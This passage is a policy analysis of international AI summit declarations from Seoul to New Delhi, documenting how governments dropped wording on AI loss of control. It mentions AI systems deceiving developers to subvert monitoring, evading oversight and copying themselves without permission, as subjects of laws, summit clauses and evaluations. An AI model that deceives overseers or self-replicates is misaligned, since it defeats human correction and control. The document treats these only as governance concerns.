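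Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain the missing framework, since the Seoul commitments cover developing a model as well as deploying it.

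### The institutes' new names

Meanwhile, some government bodies that tested these models dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States was the network's first chair, and Britain now coordinates it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the British institute described the network's change as a "re-focus" that emphasised methods for testing and evaluation. South Korea still had an "AI safety institute" in June 2026, when it agreed to work with OpenAI on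 evaluations, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

The British institute kept testing for loss of control after it was renamed. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 includes results on whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves. It is less clear whether the American institute does such testing. When the Commerce Department renamed it, the department told the new centre, CAISI, to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre contributes work on automated evaluations to the network. Better automated evaluations could improve tests for deception or self-replication, but CAISI could also use them without running those tests.

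### Whether non-binding wording matters

Supporters argue that summit declarations set the agenda and give later texts something to cite. Sceptics reply that the declarations bind nobody and lapse when governments change.

The ministers missed their own deadline on thresholds and faced no consequences, which supports the sceptics' main point. The likely reasons are that the ministers gave the job to nobody in particular and that the experts had not settled what a threshold should look like. A change of government is a poor explanation. Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the Paris summit, so the Biden administration had eight of the nearly nine months available. Britain's institute still helped to organise the session on thresholds after the country changed government in July 2024.

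Politics probably mattered more afterwards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, which makes that government unlikely to sponsor shared international limits.

The companies' commitments are better evidence for the defenders. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The ministers' plan had only a date, but the commitments also had named signatories and a document to publish, so outsiders could tell who was late. Still, Anthropic published the first framework eight months before Seoul, and some of the others might have followed without a summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the think tank IAPS, calls the commitments' practical impact "limited".

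Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. They add that developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that also requires a framework. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories to the EU code must always consider. California's law, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

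This wording is close to what the ministers wrote about evading oversight, but legislators may not have taken the idea from Seoul, because the American executive order of 2023 had already described evasion through deception. The law also shares a weakness with the voluntary system. If companies are fined for breaking their own frameworks, a company that removes a pause pledge from its framework leaves the state with less to enforce.

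Governments have continued to use voluntary texts. One is the November 2026 Paris declaration, which cites the Seoul commitments. Even the Trump administration used one in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia joined only after the summit. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation.

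## The Paris statement of February 2025

The AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 without the threshold proposals that ministers had planned in Seoul. The summit's statement does not mention thresholds or the possibility that AI systems might escape human control. France hosted the summit with India as co-chair. Both countries had signed the Seoul clause on evading oversight nine months earlier.

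The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 signatory countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Of the 27 countries that had agreed to the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 signed in Paris. The six missing from the list are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

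Some governments also endorsed a separate declaration in Paris that week on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. But that declaration is about decisions to use force, and a footnote limits the summit statement to civil uses of AI.

### Three versions of the text

Three dated versions of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* are public. Transformer obtained the draft of 30 January. Delegations from EU member states received another version on 7 February (Council of the European Union, 2025). The French president's office released the final text on 11 February (Élysée, 2025).

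| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Version of 7 February | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Work on AI governance elsewhere | Participants "take notes" of discussions in international forums | Participants "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance | Same as 30 January |
| Safety paragraph | Praise for earlier summits, a note of voluntary commitments, a promise on information integrity | Same | Same |
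| Thresholds, severe risk, evasion of oversight, misalignment | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Apart from footnotes and the list of signatories, the only substantive change was to one sentence about governance, and it was later reversed. The likely reason is that the mapping was never published, and it would have been awkward for governments to announce one that nobody outside the working group could read. Singh and Verdier explained in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their working group had compiled a review of governance initiatives from what the organisations running them had declared. The rapporteurs had no means or authority to check those declarations, so they decided not to publish the review.

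In all three versions, participants recognize the need to learn more about AI and jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters must have meant "through". The uncorrected error suggests that nobody edited the text closely in its last twelve days. Late changes were still possible, as the governance sentence shows, but the safety paragraph stayed exactly the same.

### What was left on safety

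The safety paragraph has three sentences. In the first, participants write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", a phrase that technology companies use for the teams that deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content. In the second, they "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, call them "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

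The statement uses the word "risks" only in its reference to information integrity. Information integrity is about whether people can rely on what they read, see and hear, so the main threats to it are fabricated images, cloned voices and automated propaganda, most of which involve a person misusing AI. *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, welcomed the reference as new but warned that the signatories had not committed to any concrete measures.

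The Paris statement does not name loss of control, describe a mechanism for it, call it severe or promise to address it, so the answer to all four questions asked of the Bletchley and Seoul texts is no for Paris. The governments' one promise about risk concerns something else.

An analysis on eTrade for all, a trade and development website, treated the verb "noted" as very weak recognition of AI safety and the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as a sign of reduced ambition. The word "statement" is weaker evidence than the verb, because ministers also used it for the summit text with the strongest wording on control.

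Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources read the Paris statement more generously, saying that it "builds on" the earlier declarations. The text gives little support for this, since its signatories praised the earlier summits without repeating any of their conclusions about risk. But the department also described work outside the statement. Australia took part in a strand of the summit devoted to the network of AI safety institutes, the international scientific report and the companies' safety commitments, and the network held its second meeting in Paris.

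The signatories did not mention the scientific report in their statement, although governments had commissioned it at Bletchley and its first full edition had come out only the month before. They reaffirmed a commitment to set up a scientific panel under the United Nations. In September 2026, that panel concluded that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system.

### Whether anyone took control wording out

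According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed versions of the statement to national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted a revised text on 4 February. The versions of 14 and 21 January are not public, so either could have contained a passage on control that was removed by the end of the month.

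There is some evidence that the draft statement was cut, but none that the cuts removed anything on safety. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the organisers had scaled back their ambitions "again". Hersey's summary mentions human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance, as well as a larger role for the UN and a smaller one for the OECD. It describes no cuts to safety content. Transformer, which got its draft from several sources, criticised the lack of follow-up to Bletchley and Seoul but did not report that any earlier version had included such follow-up.

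France's attitude before the drafting began is better evidence that the wording was never there. Seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control. A host with this view would have left loss of control out of its first draft, so there would have been no wording to delete. Another government may have asked for a passage on control and been refused, but the resulting texts would be the same. There is no published record of the delegations' proposals that would settle this.

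No EU government recorded an objection to the omission when the member states approved the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that every delegation voted in favour on 6 February. Only Italy added a statement, saying it wanted more details before deciding whether to join a new platform for public-interest AI. These governments had no general objection to addressing loss of control, since the EU's AI Act was already set to regulate such risks from powerful models.

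Another explanation for the omission is that too many governments had to agree. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, says in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, the search for the "smallest common denominator" often leads to a weak statement or platitudes. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also argues that consensus was much harder to reach in Paris, which had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, than at Bletchley, which was limited to about 100 people representing 30 countries.

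The size of the summit probably accounts for some of the vagueness, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out control. The organisers could have reused the Bletchley phrase "issues of control", which China, India, Brazil and the United States had all accepted. The subject was also already missing on 30 January, before the drafters had filled in the number of countries.

### The French organisers' reasons

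The French case was partly economic. In 2024 a commission appointed by the French government published a report on AI that, according to Pouget, largely dismissed the risks from frontier models as hype. The commission suggested that talk of these risks helped justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, later organised the Paris summit as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy.

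The commission also objected to a rule in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order that required American computing providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models. According to Pouget, the commission saw the rule as a way for the United States to hold back AI developers abroad, make economic spying easier and entrench its dominance. The same order contains the closest known precedent for the Seoul clause on evading oversight, so French officials had reason to associate such wording with rules they thought would hurt French companies like Mistral, although the Seoul clause itself imposed no such rules.

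The organisers also wanted to bring in more countries. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, only seven countries were taking part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 were in none of them. The organisers wrote that emerging and developing countries were asking for access to AI services and help with skills, without becoming dependent on others. They responded with the public-interest platform, which was to provide shared datasets, open-source tools and training. Chile, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and India were among its nine founding members.

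These aims explain much of what went into the statement. The press kit lists five strands of work: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers cited a forecast that AI would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called that unsustainable. They proposed a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) summarised the programme as three objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable" AI, less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive governance.

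The statement could have included a sentence on loss of control, since it also covered energy, jobs, copyright and linguistic diversity, but the organisers had deliberately chosen a different emphasis. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes Bouverot's explanation for removing "safety" from the summit's name. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people from "being on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

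The press kit covers risk under the trust strand, with promises to work on cyber security, manipulated information and "serious risks that could result from malicious use", all of which involve people using AI to do harm. Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, wrote in the press kit that "society must remain in control", but he meant that people should decide collectively what AI is for.

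### The "science fiction" remark

Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Her claims in an interview shortly before the summit were a little narrower. Asked about AI systems escaping human control, she said there was no evidence of that risk "today". She applied the term science fiction to the mood around the Bletchley summit, when tools like ChatGPT were new. She added that the organisers wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

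In the press kit, Bouverot describes "a shift from science fiction to reality" as one of the summit's aims, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

France had not rejected the whole subject. In May 2024 it had issued a joint declaration with China that, according to Neuillé, addressed safety and existential risks. A week before the summit, it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute. In an article dated 14 February, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" first among the concerns that AI raises, ahead of concentrations of power and the consequences for jobs and the environment.

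On the most charitable reading, France held that loss of control deserved study but that the evidence was too thin for a summit text. This view is reasonable, but it does not explain why France treated the subject differently in Paris than in Seoul. The hedged Seoul clause already allowed for uncertain evidence, and the evidence had grown since then. In its response to the summit, Anthropic cited its own research showing that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even after training that seemed harmless.

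Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report, disagreed with Bouverot about what to do without a consensus. He accepted that experts differed widely on how likely AI was to escape human control, but argued that the possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions before they agreed. Under Bouverot's approach, governments would wait for scientists to agree, which may not happen until after a serious incident.

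### India's part as co-chair

India had a substantive role. The press kit lists it as a member of the steering committee and all five working groups, and as co-chair of the group on global governance. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry ran that group with the French diplomat Henri Verdier. Over seven months, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

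In the statement that closed the group's work, Singh and Verdier warned against a "race to the bottom" that would lose sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety and respect for human dignity". They included "robustness, security and safety" among the recognised principles of AI governance. Their list of problems includes environmental impact, market access, linguistic preservation and military use, but not loss of control.

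France and India, the co-chairs, signed the statement jointly, so it is hard to tell which priorities were India's. Access to AI for poorer countries clearly suited both governments. Neither publicly explained why the statement had no equivalent of the loss-of-control clause that both had accepted in Seoul, and nothing published shows India asking for such wording or opposing it.

### Reactions to the text

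The harshest critics thought the signatories had avoided the main problem. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", and that it ignored the security risks of superintelligent systems while company heads were racing to build them. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, found only platitudes in the draft and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems.

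The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, according to CSIS. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, later called it a step backwards for international collaboration and asked for the next summit to work towards "secure, controllable, and beneficial AI".

Company heads disagreed about the summit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement that mentioned "loss of control". He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, so his disappointment was only partly about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more cheerful. *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025) reported him saying that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and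 Seoul, and that people were excited and starting to think the technology could be made safe.

Other critics, who had no particular interest in loss of control, also found the text weak. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with real-world harms or with inequalities between large technology companies and smaller countries. Galissaire doubted that the signatories shared any understanding of words like "inclusive" and "sustainable". These objections are awkward for the organisers, who had defended the change of subject as a move towards present-day problems.

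Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was more positive. He told Transformer that the planned observatory on AI's energy use was an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international efforts against "systemic risks and group-based harms".

In a commentary for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet criticised the summit's programme as well as the text. They complained that the summit had sidelined the hundred scientists behind the international report and had no session for companies to follow up on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. CSIS found that discussion of losing human control had moved to the side events, where Bengio was a constant presence.

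The French government did not respond when Transformer asked about the leaked draft, but outside commentators defended the change of direction. The analysis on eTrade for all called the summit a success because it had turned attention from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. It also praised the statement's explicit call for "avoiding market concentration", which directly addresses the French worry about dominant companies.

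Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* offers a different account of why earlier summits took up the subject. In this account, policymakers were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a flexible term. It let them work on cyber security, national security and disinformation while keeping the most worried people content. This plausibly describes Bletchley, with its vague "issues of control". It fits Seoul less well, because ministers who wanted to stay vague had no need to write about AI systems deceiving people and copying themselves without permission.

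## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had both agreed to the Seoul clause on AI evading human oversight, but neither signed the Paris statement, which has no such clause. The Law Gazette wrote that they refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain explained its decision the same day, and its ministers were still repeating that explanation in July. The United States declined to explain, so outsiders have had to infer its reasons from a speech by Vice President JD Vance and from press reports citing unnamed sources.

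### What Vance told the summit

Vance spoke on 11 February, the summit's closing day, in his first major international speech since taking office. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said in extracts published by Reuters, adding that his subject was "AI opportunity". He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that power plants and chip factories would decide it (Washington Times, 2025).

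Much of the speech was about regulation. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times, has the longest extracts. Vance complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making companies take down content, and the EU's data protection law for imposing compliance costs on small firms. He asked for international rules that would foster AI rather than "strangle" it, so he did not reject such rules altogether. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the time of the Paris summit. They took a harder line at the UN Security Council later that year.

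Vance attacked China without naming it. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The Wire quotes his warning that working with such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Worldcrunch reported that he had left the previous evening's official dinner just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

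China's presence is unlikely to have been the reason for the US refusal. No published account reports that Vance objected to sharing a text with Beijing. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) records that the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China a year later.

### The words Washington disliked

No American official has explained on the record which parts of the statement were unacceptable. The best-sourced account is a Financial Times report, available in full as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks. The Times reported that the United States had pushed to remove several phrases, but gave no source. Two think tanks, CSIS and RUSI, later relayed similar explanations. CSIS used the word "reportedly", and RUSI's *What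 Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* called its version "widely speculated".

| Reported objection | Passage in the statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | "Reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance" | One unnamed official, in the Financial Times; CSIS, second-hand |
| International frameworks | "Taking into account international frameworks for all" | The Times, no source given |
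| Inclusivity | "Open, inclusive, transparent, ethical" AI | The Times, no source given; CSIS and RUSI, second-hand |
| Sustainability | "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" | The Times, no source given; CSIS, second-hand |
| Diversity | References to gender equality and linguistic diversity | CSIS and RUSI, second-hand |

The statement also refers to the UN several times. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the opening paragraph promises faster progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. An objection to multilateralism would apply to these references, but nobody reported that the Americans had objected to them specifically.

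None of the reported objections concerns AI escaping control. The French organisers had left out loss of control, a subject the Trump administration would probably have disliked, but had written at length about others that it disliked at least as much. The text still included "safety" in Vance's sense. The signatories' only promise about risk concerned "information integrity". In the same speech, Vance condemned "policing so-called misinformation", so the one risk they named was one he regarded as a pretext for censorship. This is an inference from the speech, since no report mentions an American complaint about that sentence.

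The refusal surprised few people. When Transformer published the leaked draft a week earlier, it doubted that the administration would sign a text so full of "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Worldcrunch's analysis attributed the problem to worldview, which would mean that no edit could have made the text acceptable. The United States later signed the declaration in New Delhi, which counts against that explanation because it shows that the administration would endorse a summit declaration whose terms it could accept.

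If The Times was right, the Americans asked for changes and did not get them. On 7 February the Council of the European Union circulated the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with only a minor update to the title, and the final version contains all the disputed phrases. The United States therefore seems to have had little influence over the drafting, so it is unlikely to be the reason the text leaves out loss of control.

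### Britain's explanation

The British government said that it "agreed with much of" the statement, but that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". A spokesman for the prime minister added that the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

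Ministers have hardly added to this since. Vallance (2025) used almost the same sentence two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, and Twycross (2025) did so that July in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. The question to Vallance also asked whether Britain intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration, but his answer did not mention any.

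Both official complaints are about what the text lacked, but other British comments suggest that the government also disliked something in it. The minister responsible for AI said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). An unnamed person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", though it is hard to see what a non-binding text with so few commitments would have restricted. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

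"Harder questions around national security" could include loss of control, which the British institute kept testing for under its new name. But the phrase fits cyberattacks and weapons at least as well, and no minister said which questions the government had in mind. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) asked what Britain thought everyone else was missing, but the answer came from Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, rather than from the government. The dangers he listed included hacking, bioweapons and losing control of AI bots that "run wild" on the internet.

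Some people who wanted a stronger text were still encouraged by the refusal. The RUSI commentary that had criticised the summit for sidelining scientists included the refusal among the hopeful developments for AI safety.

### Whether London followed Washington

Many observers thought the official explanation was a cover for siding with the Americans. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas saw both "a strategic alignment with the US" and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had already told Transformer that if the Americans stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

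The timing gives this reading some support. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that American objections became public first. On Monday 10 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain was still "in negotiations", and called the United States an "unignorable force". On Tuesday the refusal became public, and the prime minister's spokesman said that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because the press had already reported the American complaints and Kyle's department was negotiating over the same text.

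The British government repeatedly denied that it had sided with the new US administration. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said on the day. The next morning Alex Norris, a communities minister, also rejected the suggestion, telling Sky News "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). These denials are weak evidence by themselves, because a government that had followed Washington would probably have said the same.

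Britain's actions that week are better evidence. It signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not share the reported American aversion to the word "sustainable". Kyle said on the Monday that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington and would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies. Both policies were closer to what Vance attacked the next day than anything in the Paris statement was.

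Britain may still have deferred to the United States in a narrower sense. Signing the summit's main text without the United States would have drawn attention to the difference between the two governments in a way that a side agreement on cybersecurity would not. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Most plausibly, Britain thought the text was poor and saw little to gain from signing it, and the American refusal made it easier to stay out. No published document or named official confirms this.

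### Whether control wording was the reason

There is no evidence that the United States refused because the statement might mention loss of control. The draft of 30 January had no such wording, and no report describes an attempt to add it while the Americans were deciding. They probably would have resisted it, although this is a guess. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which described models evading human control. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, later recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Apart from the anonymous briefings, the only evidence of why the United States refused is Vance's speech, which explains the administration's attitude to AI policy but not its objections to particular words.

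It is even less likely that Washington refused because loss of control was missing. Nothing Vance is reported to have said points that way.

Britain's reasons are harder to judge, because it did complain about an omission. It had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted Seoul, so its officials knew what an earlier text had said about evading oversight. If the removal of that wording had been their main objection, they could have said so on several occasions between February and July. Britain also endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after Paris, although that text has no wording on loss of control either. Loss of control may have been one of the "harder questions", but the public record does not show that Britain refused to sign because of it.

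### What China said in Paris

China signed, and it sent a more senior representative than before. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out that a vice minister had gone to Bletchley, whereas Zhang, who attended the Paris summit as President Xi Jinping's special representative, was a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that the delegation still kept a low profile.

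Zhang's speech was mostly about development and cooperation. According to Xinhua's official account, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security" and share the results. He called for AI "for good", wider access to its benefits and better global governance. The account mentions no danger of AI escaping human control.

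Three weeks earlier at Davos, Chinese Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had been blunter. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a common term for a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes on a car, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. He was warning about countries racing each other, though a race could make loss of control more likely. Concordia AI also reports that in January a Chinese standards committee put loss of control on a draft list of subjects for future technical standards, so its absence from Zhang's reported remarks does not mean that Chinese officials ignored it.

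The clearest Chinese statement in Paris about controlling AI came from Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who spoke at a side event with Yoshua Bengio on 10 February. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in 2019 that if the United States and China worked together, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control", but that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also records her saying that China paid close attention to international discussions of the risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. She blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology for damaging the atmosphere for cooperation.

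The next day, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at another side event, presenting it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's core focus was catastrophic risk from advanced AI. France and India had announced their own equivalents in January, and neither country had discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

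The association mainly represents China abroad and does not appear to test models itself, although some of its members do. Its leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible, but the association's exact relationship to the state is unclear. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

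## The New Delhi declaration of February 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, endorsed this one, as did China and Russia. The declaration has no wording on loss of control, and it lacks the vocabulary governments had used for such dangers at earlier summits. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "safety", "frontier", "oversight", "misalignment", "risk", "control", "harm" or "threat".

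### The passage on security

The declaration has seven thematic passages, one for each of the summit's "chakras", or pillars. In the passage closest to the subject of control, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They wanted secure AI for the sake of trust and benefits, whereas ministers in Seoul had wanted safeguards because a model might pose severe risks.

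They then note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase doesn't specify what these are security aspects of. An "aspect" need not be a problem, and "potential" leaves open whether any exist. The Bletchley phrase "issues of control" was also vague, but it identified control as what might go wrong.

"Security" can mean protecting an AI system from people who want to steal, tamper with or trick it. The signatories probably meant this, since the same sentence mentions "security in AI systems". The word can also mean protecting a country from cyberattacks or weapons that AI makes easier to produce. On that reading, a government could argue that the phrase covers a model that copies itself to other computers without permission, though other signatories would not have to agree.

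Some journalists read more into the passage than it contains. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today described a cautious tone on safety risks, "from misinformation and surveillance to fears of the creation of devastating new pathogens", but none of these examples is in the declaration.

The signatories also recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". In Seoul, ministers had accepted that governments should promote outside evaluations of risky models and help to identify thresholds. Under the New Delhi wording, companies take the lead and decide what to do, including whether to test their models for deception. The Seoul company commitments were also voluntary, but they had specific terms and a deadline, whereas "industry-led voluntary measures" could be anything a company already does. Each government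 can judge for itself which policy frameworks are "appropriate".

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and the signatories "take note" of something six times. The closest they come to a promise is saying they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". They do not name loss of control, describe how it might happen, call it severe or promise to act on it, so the answer to all four questions is no, as it was for Paris. The Paris signatories did praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to address one kind of risk, but the New Delhi signatories mention no earlier summit.

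### The drafts and the one-day delay

Two drafts of the declaration are public, both in papers for EU member states. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated 10 February, and its *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) is dated 13 February. The two drafts have the same wording. Before publication, the organisers corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", made a couple of smaller changes, and filled in the list of endorsers. They did not change the passage on security.

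The declaration was due on Friday 20 February but came out a day later. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the Friday that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The drafts support this explanation. Governments published the text that EU delegations had received eight days before, so any argument over substance during the extra day did not change it.

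Any dispute that changed the declaration's substance therefore came before 10 February. The Council labelled that day's version "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, refers in its title to "preparing a statement or declaration" for the summit. A working party was to consider the document a week later. No draft from January has become public.

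The best first-hand account of a disagreement is *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which reported that the EU had felt "initial unease over implied commitments in the draft declaration". The reported objection was to being committed to India's new initiatives. This could explain some of the declaration's ten uses of "voluntary", although other governments may have asked for them too. The article did not mention a dispute over safety or control.

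### Two changes of name

India had used the word "safety" freely while preparing the summit. One of its seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and on 11 December 2025 the group met in Chennai to discuss the proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for developing countries. IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the meeting's programme, lists a keynote speech, a panel and a closed roundtable on the proposal. The panel was to include people from the UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

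By 10 February, the corresponding pillar in the draft declaration had become "Secure and Trusted AI", and the collection had become the "Trusted AI Commons". The working group kept its name. After the summit, the Carnegie Endowment still introduced Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras as co-chair of the "Safe and Trusted AI Working Group".

The Commons was still recognisably about safety. According to CPPR, an Indian think tank, the framework describes an open repository of technical safety resources, including evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and ways to reduce bias. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. By the end of February, the United States had not endorsed the framework, but UNICEF and twenty-two countries had, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

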